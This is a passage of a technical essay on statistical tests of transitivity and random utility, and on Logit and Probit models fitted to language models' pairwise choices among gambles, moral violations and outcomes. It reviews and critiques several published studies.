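Majority choices also form a cycle when a language model chooses A over B with probability 0.6, B over C with probability 0.6 and A over C with probability 0.4. Yet every call may follow a ranking. The model could follow the ranking A, B, C in 40% of calls and each of the rankings B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A in 20%. For this reason, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, recommend abandoning weak stochastic transitivity as a test of individual preferences. That goes too far if the aim is to find out whether one utility function can represent a language model's majority choices, since weak stochastic transitivity is exactly the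 condition for that. Random utility is the right condition for testing whether every answer could have come from some ranking.

Moderate stochastic transitivity implies the triangle inequality. If P(A,C) is at least the smaller of P(A,B) and P(B,C), then P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) is at most the larger of the two, which cannot exceed 1. The 0.9 threshold does not imply the triangle inequality, as the last column of the table shows.

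### More than five options

With up to five options, if every triple satisfies the triangle inequalities, some mixture of rankings reproduces all the choice probabilities. The inequalities no longer guarantee this when there are six or more options.

Choice probabilities can satisfy the triangle inequality on every triple and still not fit any mixture of rankings. Suppose a language model chooses among six options. It picks A over D, B over E and C over F half the time. It never picks A over E or F, B over D or F, or C over D or E, and it splits evenly on the remaining pairs. If a ranking places A above D, the order must run E, A, D, B, because E always beats A and D always beats B. That places E above B, so no ranking can have both A above D and B above E. The same argument rules out combining either of these with C above F. Since a ranking can have at most one of the three, their probabilities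 can't add up to more than 1 in any mixture of rankings, but here they add up to 1.5.

The number of inequalities needed to rule out every case of this kind grows quickly with the number of options. For five options, the 20 triangle inequalities are enough, along with the requirement that probabilities lie between 0 and 1. According to Regenwetter and colleagues' 2010 paper, the full list has 910 inequalities for six options, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight.

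A computer can avoid the list by working with the rankings directly. Seven options have 5,040 possible rankings and 21 pairs. We write each ranking as a row of 21 ones and zeros, with a one wherever the first option in the pair ranks higher. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, then searches for a weighted average of these rows that equals the observed choice probabilities. If one exists, the choices satisfy random utility. As with three options, many sets of weights usually fit, so passing the test doesn't show which rankings the language model follows. Chawla and colleagues address that question by fitting particular mixtures to the data. Ten options have 3.6 million rankings, and listing every ranking of the 50 items in their experiments would be impossible. An analyst with that many items has to test smaller subsets or check only the triangle inequalities.

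### How to test tallies for cycles

The best-known experiment on cycles used gambles designed to cause them. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky offered students pairs drawn from five gambles, running from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Neighboring gambles differed by 1/24 in the chance of winning and 25 cents in the prize. A person who ignores such a small difference in odds will choose the larger prize between neighbors, but may choose the better odds between the two ends of the list, where the difference is hard to ignore, which creates a cycle. Tversky selected eight of 18 volunteers who seemed prone to such choices, had them choose 20 times from each pair, and concluded that people can have intransitive preferences.

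The usual way to calculate a p-value assumes that the best-fitting probabilities can move in any direction. When data violate an inequality, the best permitted fit lies on the edge of the permitted region, so this assumption fails and the p-value is wrong. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected for this and found only one statistically significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity in Tversky's data.

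*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) reanalyzed the same data with the random utility condition and again found one significant violation among the eight students. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 18 people who had not been selected for inconsistency, using three sets of five gambles and 20 choices per pair. Two of the 54 sets of choices significantly violated random utility, and both came from the same person. At the 5% level, chance alone could produce two or three violations.

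Their reanalysis also shows that counting violations can mislead, because many tiny violations can be weaker evidence than one large violation. One of Tversky's students violated six triangle inequalities with a p-value of 0.34, while another violated only one with a p-value of 0.20. The share of cyclic triples in a language model's choices, which Mazeika and colleagues report, calls for the same caution.

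Another approach is to compare two accounts of the data. In the unconstrained benchmark, each pair has its own choice probability, and all combinations of probabilities are equally likely in advance, including those with cycles. The constrained account allows only the combinations that meet the condition and treats those as equally likely. The Bayes factor is the probability of the observed tallies under the constrained account divided by their probability under the benchmark. It has a convenient form:

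Bayes factor = (probability that the condition holds, given the data) / (probability that it holds before any data),

where the benchmark supplies both probabilities.

For three options, weak stochastic transitivity holds in 75% of the space of possible choice probabilities. After tallies of 14, 15 and 17 out of 20, the probability that it holds is 99.9%, so the Bayes factor is 0.999 / 0.75, or 1.33. A larger experiment could hardly raise the Bayes factor, since the probability that the constraint holds cannot exceed 1. Researchers commonly call a Bayes factor above 3.16 substantial evidence for a constraint and one below 0.316 substantial evidence against it. A test with three options can therefore never provide substantial evidence for weak stochastic transitivity.

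| Number of options | Share of the space that meets weak stochastic transitivity | Highest possible Bayes factor | Share that meets random utility | Highest possible Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 1.3 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 38% | 2.7 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 12% | 8.5 | 5% | about 20 |

The shares come from Regenwetter and colleagues' 2010 paper, and they are the reason experimenters like to use five options. With five, a chooser with no consistent ranking is unlikely to meet either condition by luck.

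### Llama's choices between gambles

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of Meta's Llama on gambles of this kind. Half were base models, which only learn to continue text, and half were further trained to follow instructions or chat. The gambles came in five sets of five, three of the sets from Tversky. Each question had six versions, with the odds as fractions or percentages and the prizes in one of three formats. Each language model answered every version ten times in each order, for 60,000 trials in total. The prompt ended partway through a sentence about choosing a gamble, so that the next token had to be the choice.

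The researchers pooled the two orders, which left 20 observations per pair, and calculated 600 Bayes factors, half for weak stochastic transitivity and half for random utility. Only 11 fell below 0.316, ten of them violations of random utility and one of weak stochastic transitivity. Seven came from the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, and none came from a base model. Six of the 11 occurred when the question showed odds as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign.

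A rate of 11 in 600 sounds like strong evidence of consistency, but 20 observations per pair can only detect a pronounced cycle. Suppose three of five gambles form a cycle and the choices on all other pairs are firm. If each link in the cycle wins 15 times out of 20, the Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity is about 0.34, which counts as inconclusive. The chance of detecting the cycle therefore depends heavily on its strength:

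| True choice probability on each link of the cycle | Chance that the Bayes factor falls below 0.316 |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7% |
| 0.75 | 23% |
| 0.80 | 52% |
| 0.85 | 81% |

Random utility is even harder to violate with a cycle of this kind, because the three choice probabilities around the cycle must add up to more than 2. If each link wins 65% of the time, the sum is only 1.95, so the cycle is consistent with random utility and no amount of data would count against the model. In a study of people, Regenwetter and colleagues estimated that 20 choices per pair would detect 77% of random utility violations. But they drew those violations at random from the whole space of choice probabilities, where most points lie far from the permitted region.

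Pooling the two orders causes a different problem. A language model that answers "Gamble 1" every time gets a tally of exactly 10 out of 20 for every pair. The Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity is 1, because the data are equally compatible with every pattern of majorities. The Bayes factor for random utility is close to its maximum of 20, because even splits lie in the middle of the permitted region. The test therefore strongly supports the view that the model draws its answers from consistent rankings, even though the model ignores the gambles.

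Song and colleagues (2025) also report that random utility was the better-supported condition for most of the Llama models, and consistently for the base models. This could mean that these models switch between rankings, or equally that many of their pooled choices were close to 50–50. The Bayes factors cannot distinguish these two explanations.

Position effects can also cause violations of random utility. Suppose a language model answers "Gamble 1" for A against C in both orders, but chooses consistently on every other pair. It then chooses A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times and A over C 10 times. The Bayes factor is below 0.1 for random utility and about 4 for weak stochastic transitivity, so the first condition appears to fail and the second appears to hold. Some of the ten violations of random utility may have arisen this way. The researchers suggest instead that random utility failed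 more often because it is the stricter condition. Separate tallies for each order would help to decide between these explanations.

Their 2026 follow-up tested 20 language models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, on the same gambles, and read first-token probabilities instead of sampling. Averaged over both orders at temperature 1, the probabilities failed weak stochastic transitivity in 30% of tests when the odds were written as fractions and in 22% when they were written as percentages. The earlier experiment had found only one failure in 300.

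Much of the gap probably comes from the scoring, although the two experiments also used different sets of language models. The follow-up compared exact probabilities with the threshold, so a cycle made of probabilities like 0.51 counted as a failure. Twenty samples could not reliably detect such a weak cycle. A test also failed if any of its ten triples was cyclic. Of the 6,000 triples that Song and colleagues classified in 2026, only 330 (5.5%) were cyclic, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were a coin toss.

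In 222 of the 330 cycles, the language model favored the larger prize between similar gambles and the better odds between dissimilar ones, as Tversky's theory predicts for people. The researchers add that language models violate transitivity far more often than people do on these gambles. This comparison is unfair to the language models because the studies of people allowed for sampling error, while the follow-up had no sampling error.

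Almost no language model met the 0.9 threshold once the researchers had averaged the results from the two orders, although many more met it in each order separately. We would expect this if a language model is confident in both orders but gives different answers. The follow-up also tested whether language models become more consistent when they see their earlier choices, by giving 12 of them a record of their last ten choices before each new question. The number of tests that met weak stochastic transitivity fell for all 12, from an average of about 23 out of 30 to about 11. So asking several questions in one conversation is not a reliable way to get a consistent ranking, at least with language models of this kind.

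### Rankings of moral violations

Wasson and colleagues used the same methods on moral judgments. They took seven principles from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into categories. The principles were physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Each was represented by one-sentence descriptions of violations, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows or a tenant bribing a landlord. The violations were grouped into six blocks according to human ratings of their seriousness. Within each block, each language model chose the morally worse violation in all 21 pairs, seeing each pair once in each order.

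The five language models were Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all with reasoning switched off. The researchers read the first-token probability of each answer and treated each combination of language model, block and order as a separate choice set. Of the 60 sets, 36 satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, 8 met the 0.9 threshold and 13 satisfied random utility.

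| Language model | Weak stochastic transitivity | 0.9 threshold | Random utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that most choice sets had weak or unstable orderings, but their results also support a more favorable interpretation. With seven options, random answers would pass the weak test in only about 0.24% of sets, because so few of the possible patterns of majority choices form a ranking. The language models passed it in 60% of sets. Most of the failures were also small, as the researchers list just one cyclic triple out of 35 in 15 of the 24 sets that failed. Random answers would produce about nine.

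The instability of the results across orders is harder to excuse. Five language models each saw six blocks in two orders, giving 30 comparisons. Reversing the order changed the ranking or the list of cyclic triples in 26 of them, and in eight it changed whether the choices met weak stochastic transitivity. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders for three blocks, DeepSeek for one, and the other three models for none. In Grok's fourth block, reversing the order moved the violation of physical care from the worst of the seven to the second least bad.

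Position effects can make a language model look consistent here too. Suppose an experimenter always lists A before B and B before C. A language model that always picks the first option will then produce the ranking A, B, C with certainty and meet all five conditions. If the experimenter reverses the order, the model will produce the ranking C, B, A and again meet all five. Only comparing the two orders exposes the problem. Several of the reversals that Wasson and colleagues found, including Grok's in the first block, almost exactly invert a ranking.

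The researchers then averaged each language model's 12 probabilities for each pair of principles, as many studies of AI morality do in some form. The averages for four of the five models satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and random utility. These four models had nearly identical rankings, all with physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini's averages satisfied random utility even though none of its 12 individual sets did.

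If several sets of choice probabilities each satisfy random utility, their average does too, because a mixture of mixtures of rankings is still a mixture of rankings. The average can also satisfy it when individual sets do not. When the sets disagree, averaging pulls probabilities toward 0.5, where random utility is easiest to satisfy. Averaging can make weak stochastic transitivity either hold or fail. As an example of failure, the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 for P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(A,C) fit the ranking A, B, C, and the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0 fit the ranking B, C, A. Their average is 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which gives the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A.

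Wasson and colleagues call the averaged rankings an artifact and state that these rankings matched none of the individual sets. This is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but their detailed results for GPT-5.2 list the averaged ranking in both orders of the fourth block.

Averaging alone also can't explain why four language models agreed. Averages of unrelated answers would tend to satisfy random utility, but each language model would end up with a different ranking. The agreement suggests that the language models share a tendency, though it is weaker than the effects of order and wording in any single set. It is less clear what this tendency concerns. People had rated the loyalty violation as the least serious in every block and the physical care violation as among the most serious. The language models may have recognized only that running over a squirrel is worse than holding a bake sale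 for a rival team, and we could infer little from that about how they weigh care against loyalty in general.

### Pass and fail when there is no sampling error

First-token probabilities have no sampling error, so a researcher can check whether they meet a condition without a p-value or Bayes factor. But the result applies only to the exact prompts used, and slightly different wording could reverse it.

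The pass or fail result also doesn't show how large a violation is. A cycle of three probabilities of 0.51 fails weak stochastic transitivity, and so does a cycle of three probabilities of 0.99. The first cycle might disappear if the researcher changed a comma, and it would have almost no effect on what the language model does. A more informative report would give the smallest change in the probabilities that would satisfy the condition and compare it with how much the probabilities change across orders and wordings.

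Random utility has the opposite problem, since a language model can fail it by being too certain. If P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both 0.999 and P(A,C) is 0.99, the sum in the triangle inequality is 1.008, which exceeds the limit of 1. Yet this language model would follow the ranking A, B, C at least 99 times out of 100 on every pair, so it would be a mistake to say it lacks a ranking. An experimenter who sampled 20 answers per pair would most likely see all 20 agree with that ranking on every pair. Llama 4's only set that met the 0.9 threshold failed random utility, possibly because of this kind of near-certainty.

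Temperature can also change whether a language model meets the 0.9 threshold. A model with a choice probability of 0.75 on every pair fails at temperature 1 but passes at temperature 0.5, where 0.75 becomes 0.90. If each pair is shown in only one order, temperature has no effect on weak stochastic transitivity, because it never changes which answer is more likely.

Lowering the temperature can make choices that satisfy random utility violate it. Probabilities of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.70 at temperature 1 satisfy the condition, with a sum of 0.90. At temperature 0.5 they become about 0.94, 0.94 and 0.84, and the sum rises to 1.04. At a low enough temperature, any triple that violates moderate stochastic transitivity also violates random utility, provided its majority choices form a ranking. Raising the temperature pushes every probability toward 0.5, where the condition always holds. In Song and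 colleagues' 2026 data, the average number of tests that met random utility rose from 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30 as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2. They attribute the rise to this compression, not to more coherent preferences.

First-token probabilities measure only choices made without reasoning, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the rankings more stable. Testing this requires sampling, which means using Bayes factors again, and these need large samples.

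Cycles that persist when the presentation changes deserve the most attention. In the second block, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both produced the same cycle in both orders. It involved a staff member interrupting a mayor's speech, a boy comparing a woman to her overweight bulldog, and a former general refusing to buy American products. Neither a preference for the first position nor sampling error can explain a cycle that appears in both orders with exact probabilities. The next things to check are the cycle's size and then whether it persists when the researcher rewords the three descriptions.

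## Fitting Logit and Probit models to a language model's choices

The tests in the previous section can establish that a language model's choices fit a ranking. The Logit and Probit choice models can also measure how far apart the options are and make numerical predictions for pairs that the researcher never asked about, which the tests can't do. To use these models, the researcher has to assume a particular distribution of noise and apply it to every pair.

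### From utility plus noise to a choice probability

Logit and Probit are both random utility models, which treat an option's utility in a given trial as its average utility U plus noise z. The chooser takes A over B when U(A) + z(A) > U(B) + z(B), or equivalently when z(B) − z(A) < d, where d = U(A) − U(B). P(A,B) is therefore the probability that z(B) − z(A) is less than d.

Probit assumes normally distributed noise. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, and its variance is the sum of their variances. If the noise has standard deviation s(A) for one option and s(B) for the other, then

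P(A,B) = Φ(d / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If all options have the same amount of noise, we can measure utility in units that make the square root equal to 1, which leaves P(A,B) = Φ(d).

Logit assumes that the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has a longer tail on the high side. A Gumbel variable falls below x with probability e^(−e^(−x)). Suppose the noise on A is z. The chooser takes A if the noise on B is below d + z, which has probability e^(−e^(−(d+z))). We then average this over all values of z, weighting each by its density, e^(−z) × e^(−e^(−z)). Substituting t = e^(−z) turns the average into the integral of e^(−t(1 + e^(−d))) from t = 0 to infinity, and the result is

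P(A,B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Solving for d gives d = ln(P(A,B) / P(B,A)), so the utility difference is the log-odds of the choice.

### Fitting the running example

The researcher estimates the utilities by finding the values that make the observed tallies most probable. If the language model picked option i over option j in k of n trials, that pair contributes P(i,j)^k × (1 − P(i,j))^(n−k). The product over all pairs is the likelihood, and software searches for the utilities that maximize it.

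The data cannot determine every number in these formulas. Adding 5 to every utility leaves every difference unchanged, so we can set U(C) to 0. Doubling all the utilities and all the noise also leaves every choice unchanged. Logit and Probit therefore fix the size of the noise, so the fitted utilities are in units of noise. If one language model has a gap of 2 between two options and another has a gap of 1, the first may have a stronger preference, or it may be half as noisy. Ratios of gaps within one language model do not have this ambiguity.

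When we fit Logit to the running example, each option's expected number of wins at the best fit equals its actual number. A beat B in 14 of 20 trials, B beat C in 15 and A beat C in 17, so A won 31 trials in total, B won 21 and C won 8. Our first guess uses the log-odds of 0.85 for A over B and 1.10 for B over C, which puts U(B) at 1.10 and U(A) at 1.95. These utilities give 17.5 expected wins for A over C instead of 17, so A's expected total is half a win too high and C's is half a win too low. Lowering both utilities slightly makes the totals match, at U(A) = 1.83 and U(B) = 1.04.

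| Pair | Observed share | Logit | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| B over C | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| A over C | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Probit gives utilities of 1.10 for A and 0.62 for B. The Logit utilities are about 1.66 times as large because Logit uses a different unit. In both models, the gap between A and B is 43% of the gap between A and C, and telling the models apart would take far more data than this.

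The fitted gap between A and B is 0.79 under Logit, with a standard error of 0.42. The 20 direct trials alone would give a standard error of 0.49. The full fit is more precise because it also uses the comparisons with C, which provide information about the gap between A and B only if the choice model is right.

A fit produces utilities even when no utility function describes the choices. When every pair has the same number of trials, the Logit fit depends only on each option's total number of wins. Suppose the language model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each in 14 of 20 trials. Every option then has 20 wins, so Logit assigns them equal utilities and predicts 0.50 for every pair. We can detect this failure by comparing the predictions with the tallies. A standard test statistic is twice the sum, over both answers to every pair, of observed count × ln(observed count / predicted count).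 It is 9.9 for the cycle (p = 0.002) and 0.05 for the running example (p = 0.82).

### What Logit requires of every triple

Under Logit, the odds of A over B are e^(U(A) − U(B)). If we multiply the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A, the utilities cancel and the product is 1. Written in terms of probabilities, this gives

P(A,B) × P(B,C) × P(C,A) = P(B,A) × P(C,B) × P(A,C).

If a chooser answers each of the three questions once, independently, the left side is the probability of the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, and the right side is the probability of the reverse cycle. Logit therefore allows cyclic answers but requires the two directions to be equally likely.

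This condition is stricter than strong stochastic transitivity. If P(A,B) is 0.70 and P(B,C) is 0.75, strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A,C) to be at least 0.75. Logit requires it to be exactly 0.875, because the odds are 7/3 × 3 = 7. In the running example, the left side of the equation is 0.079 and the right side is 0.064. The ratio is 1.24, but with 20 trials per pair its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 8, so this is only a weak test of the restriction.

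With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 choice probabilities but only n − 1 free utilities, so the model places (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent restrictions on the probabilities. That is 6 restrictions for 5 options and 124,251 for 500. Checking the triples that contain one particular option is enough, because the other restrictions follow from these.

### Fitting utilities to 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues fitted Probit models to the choices that 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary language models made among 500 outcomes, which range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers into one choice probability.

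Their version of Probit gives each outcome its own average utility and its own noise variance. A high variance means that the language model's evaluation of that outcome fluctuates a lot. Five hundred outcomes require 1,000 parameters, of which 998 are free once we fix a zero point and a unit. The three options in the running example would have four free parameters but only three choice probabilities, which is too few to determine them. Unequal variances also allow the choice model to violate strong stochastic transitivity, which matters for evidence discussed later.

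The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers used an algorithm to choose which ones to ask about. It starts with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often and fits utilities to the answers. It then selects a batch of new pairs whose fitted utilities are close and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons, asks about them, and fits again. Under Logit, a trial's information about the utility difference is roughly proportional to P(1 − P), so a trial on an evenly matched pair gives about 25 times as much information as one on a pair with a choice probability of 0.99. The researchers found that the algorithm predicted choices better than random selection with the same number of questions. An optional last step fills in unasked pairs with the choice model's own confident predictions and fits once more. Because the choice model generated these answers,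 they aren't evidence for it.

The researchers evaluated the fit by converting each predicted and observed probability into a winner and counting how often the two winners matched. This test accuracy rose steadily with the size of the language model. Larger language models were also more decisive, and the share of cyclic triples fell below 1% for the largest. The paper concludes that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense".

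Test accuracy cannot support the assumption of normal noise, because it only measures whether the choice model predicts the winner of each pair. If the choice model gives an option a probability of 0.51 and the language model chose it all 20 times, the prediction still counts as correct. Any choice model that puts the average utilities in the same order gets the same accuracy.

#### Option order

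Language models sometimes choose the same letter when the two options are swapped, as in the choice between a car and $3,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference. On pairs without a clear winner, GPT-4o favored "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored "B". As further evidence, the researchers show that, across a wide range of language models, utilities predicted held-out choices markedly better when fitted to pooled orders than when fitted without pooling.

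This is a good reason to use both orders, but it doesn't establish the interpretation. Suppose position adds a constant to the log-odds of the first option. The constant would determine the answer only when it exceeds the utility difference, so the model would choose the same letter in both orders on close pairs, and pooling would improve predictions in this case too. Repeating the letter would then mean that the preference is weaker than the position effect, not that the model is indifferent.

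Pooling also distorts the size of preferences. Suppose the language model prefers A to B by 1 unit of log-odds, and the first position adds 3 units in favor of whichever option is there. It picks A with probability 0.98 when A comes first and 0.12 when A comes second. The pooled probability is 0.55, although a difference of 1 should give 0.73. Averaging the two log-odds instead of the two probabilities recovers the correct difference. If the language model also prefers B to C by 1 unit, its pooled choices violate the triple restriction, even though it follows Logit within each order. Logit predicts 0.60 for A over C from the other two pooled pairs, but the pooled probability is 0.63.

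#### Robustness

In another appendix, the researchers tested how the presentation of the questions affected the fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into seven languages, varied the punctuation and spelling, rephrased them, replaced the labels, and placed the questions after a long software engineering task. The utilities correlated highly across these changes.

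Utilities measured with two wordings can be highly correlated over 500 very different outcomes even if the wordings order many similar outcomes differently. Suppose the true utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and each wording shifts every utility by a random amount, enough to lower the correlation between two wordings to 0.95. For two outcomes whose true utilities are 0.3 apart, the two wordings would give opposite orders roughly 29% of the time.

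The researchers also varied the temperature, and the average utilities at different temperatures correlated above 0.99. A high correlation is almost guaranteed for one-letter answers, because changing the temperature mainly rescales the utilities. The number of answers per prompt mattered more, at least for GPT-4o.

#### Exchange rates

The paper also converts utilities into exchange rates. The researchers fitted a curve, U = a × ln(N) + b, to the utility of N units of each good, then calculated what quantities of two goods have equal utility. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

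If two goods have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power (difference in b)/a. A rate of 10 requires a difference of 2.3 × a. If the language model's choices depend only weakly on the number of lives, with a slope of 0.2, a difference of 0.46 is enough. Under equal-variance Probit, that corresponds to choosing the Japanese lives 68% of the time when the numbers are equal. A large exchange rate can thus come from a strong preference between countries or from weak sensitivity to the number of lives, and we need the slope to tell which.

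### How many cycles a noisy ranking produces

A chooser who has a ranking but applies it noisily is a more useful baseline for judging a cycle rate below 1% than coin tossing, which would produce a rate of 25%.

Suppose the utilities of the outcomes follow a normal distribution, and the chooser follows equal-variance Probit. Let S be the standard deviation of the utilities divided by the standard deviation of the noise in a utility difference. With one answer per pair, the expected share of cyclic triples is

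1/4 − (3 / 2π) × arcsin(1 / (2 + 1/S²)).

Taking the majority of 20 answers has about the same effect as cutting the noise to 28% of its size. The table gives the resulting rates and how often the chooser picks the higher-utility option on an average pair.

| Spread of utilities, S | Picks the higher-utility option | Cyclic triples, one answer per pair | Cyclic triples, majority of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
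| 0.5 | 70% | 17% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 80% | 8.8% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 89% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 93% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

A chooser who picks the better option slightly more than 80% of the time already gets below 1%. This is easy on the list used by Mazeika and colleagues, because a language model that ranks an asteroid strike below a kayak will answer most of the list's pairs consistently.

A chooser can produce few cycles and mostly predictable choices without having a full ranking. For example, a chooser might sort the 500 outcomes into five equal classes, from terrible to excellent, and always pick the option from the better class. Within a class, its answers are fixed but arbitrary. A cycle requires three outcomes from the same class. About 4% of triples meet this condition, and about a quarter of those are cyclic, so the overall rate is about 1%. Utilities that capture only the five classes would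 predict about 90% of held-out choices, because they get the 80% of pairs that cross classes right and half of the rest by chance.

A language model that answered decisively but arbitrarily would produce cycles in 25% of triples, so the low cycle rate is still good evidence that one dominant scale underlies the answers. The decline in this rate with model size suggests that larger language models make finer distinctions.

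That scale may reflect the language model's own values, or only its learned knowledge of what people generally consider good news. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger language models resemble each other more closely, and they suggest that overlapping training data causes this. They also fitted utilities to the answers of a language model playing US politicians. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. A language model can therefore produce different sets of utilities on request, so a good fit is not enough to establish whose values they are.

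The paper's second kind of evidence comes from linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to a language model's internal activity. The researchers trained the probes to predict an outcome's utility from the activity it causes when presented alone. In larger language models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities. This suggests that these models represent something like the value of each outcome before the alternative is presented, although a representation of how good an outcome sounds to people would produce the same result.

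### Later uses of fitted utilities

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied the same choice model to GPT-5.1. A panel of 23 experts helped define 48 principles for AI in education, and Autenrieth wrote three scenarios for each: one that followed the principle, one neutral and one that violated it. GPT-5.1 answered each of the 10,296 possible pairs of the 144 scenarios ten times, five in each order, for a total of 102,960 calls. The highest fitted utility was 6.62, for adapting automatically to a visual impairment, and the lowest was −9.65, for portraying Western culture as superior.

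The utilities predicted the majority choice in 92.79% of pairs, and 22 of 10,000 sampled triples (0.22%) were cyclic. The accuracy covers all the pairs, including those used in the fit, so it is not a test on new data. The three versions of each principle also guarantee a wide spread of utilities, which makes choices easier to predict. GPT-5.1 still did clearly better than a chooser that only sorted the scenarios into good, neutral and bad, which would be predictable in about 84% of pairs and cyclic in about 2.7% of triples.

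We can also predict the rate of cyclic triples from how decisive the answers are. GPT-5.1 gave the same answer all ten times for 74% of pairs, which corresponds to a spread S of a little over 3. If the majority of ten answers decides each pair, the formula predicts that a single noisy ranking with this spread would produce about 0.2% cyclic triples, and Autenrieth found 0.22%.

The assumption of independent noise fits less well. With that spread, independent noise would split about 2% of the pairs evenly, but 1,018 pairs, or 10%, split five to five. Choosing by position instead of content on close pairs would explain the excess. These ties probably account for many of the 742 pairs that the utilities mispredicted, since no utility function can predict the winner of a tie.

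Researchers sometimes train a language model on invented documents to give it a particular belief, and this can disturb its other preferences. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used fitted utilities to measure this damage. They elicited pairwise preferences over a fixed set of 500 items, fitted a Probit model, and calculated decisiveness, the average of |2P(A,B) − 1| over pairs. Decisiveness is 0 if every choice is a coin toss and 1 if every choice is certain.

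| Language model | Before training | Trained directly on the documents | Training effects transplanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.73 |

In the last column, the team trained an earlier version of the language model on the documents and added the resulting changes to the finished version. Nutter and colleagues treat lower decisiveness as a loss of coherence. But because the fit can't separate utility from noise, decisiveness measures only their ratio. It would also fall if the language model's utilities moved closer together while their ranking stayed the same. Reporting held-out accuracy as well would help distinguish these cases.

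Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, fitted Logit to the medical decisions of four language models. Each language model read descriptions of patients, estimated the probability p of a disease, and separately chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. Diagnosing the disease has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive, and ruling it out has an expected cost of p times the cost of a false negative. Deferring has a fixed cost. Since the unit of cost is arbitrary, the researchers report only ratios, such as the cost of a false negative relative to a false positive.

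Depending on the language model, between 61% and 82% of decisions matched the lowest-cost action under the fitted costs. Only 24% to 60% matched under the costs the language models stated when asked. The fitted costs clearly describe the decisions better, but the comparison favors them because the researchers estimated them from the same decisions. Some language models also deferred almost every time in some settings. A low cost of deferral fits this behavior very well, but we learn little from that fit about how the language model weighs the two kinds of error.

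### Next-token probabilities as a Logit

When a language model answers with a single token, Logit seems to need no assumptions. The sampling noise that Buchanan and Foster identified has a Gumbel distribution with temperature as its scale, so the model chooses the next token exactly as in a Logit with the scores as utilities. Their proof extends the derivation above from two options to the whole vocabulary. On this view, a researcher with access to the scores can read utilities directly instead of estimating them.

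The result is true, but any chooser whose choice probabilities are all above zero has a Logit representation for a single set of options. If U(i) is defined as ln P(i), the Logit formula returns the same probabilities. Even a loaded die has Logit utilities in this sense. A set of m options has m − 1 free probabilities and m − 1 free utility differences, so the choice probabilities from a single set cannot test the model. In a forced choice between two options, one utility difference can always reproduce the one free probability.

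Unlike the die's utilities, the scores are real quantities in the computation, and the temperature scales them exactly as the formula requires. But each prompt has its own scores, so we can test whether they are utilities only by comparing prompts. If they are, the gap between the scores of A and B should stay the same when the order changes or a third option appears, and the gaps for A over B and B over C should add up to the gap for A over C.

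Buchanan and Foster tested six conditions on 12 language models, using portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation. Except in the test with identical portfolios, they mostly removed the effect of position by averaging the log-odds from the two orders, which avoids the distortion from pooling. Each score has a maximum of 1.

| Condition | What the language model has to do | Lowest score | Highest score |
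|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Put all the probability on the labels offered | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Split evenly between two identical portfolios | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | Favor a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Transitivity | Complete a chain of two choices consistently | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.00 | 1.00 |
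| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds when a clearly worse third portfolio appears | 0.12 | 0.92 |

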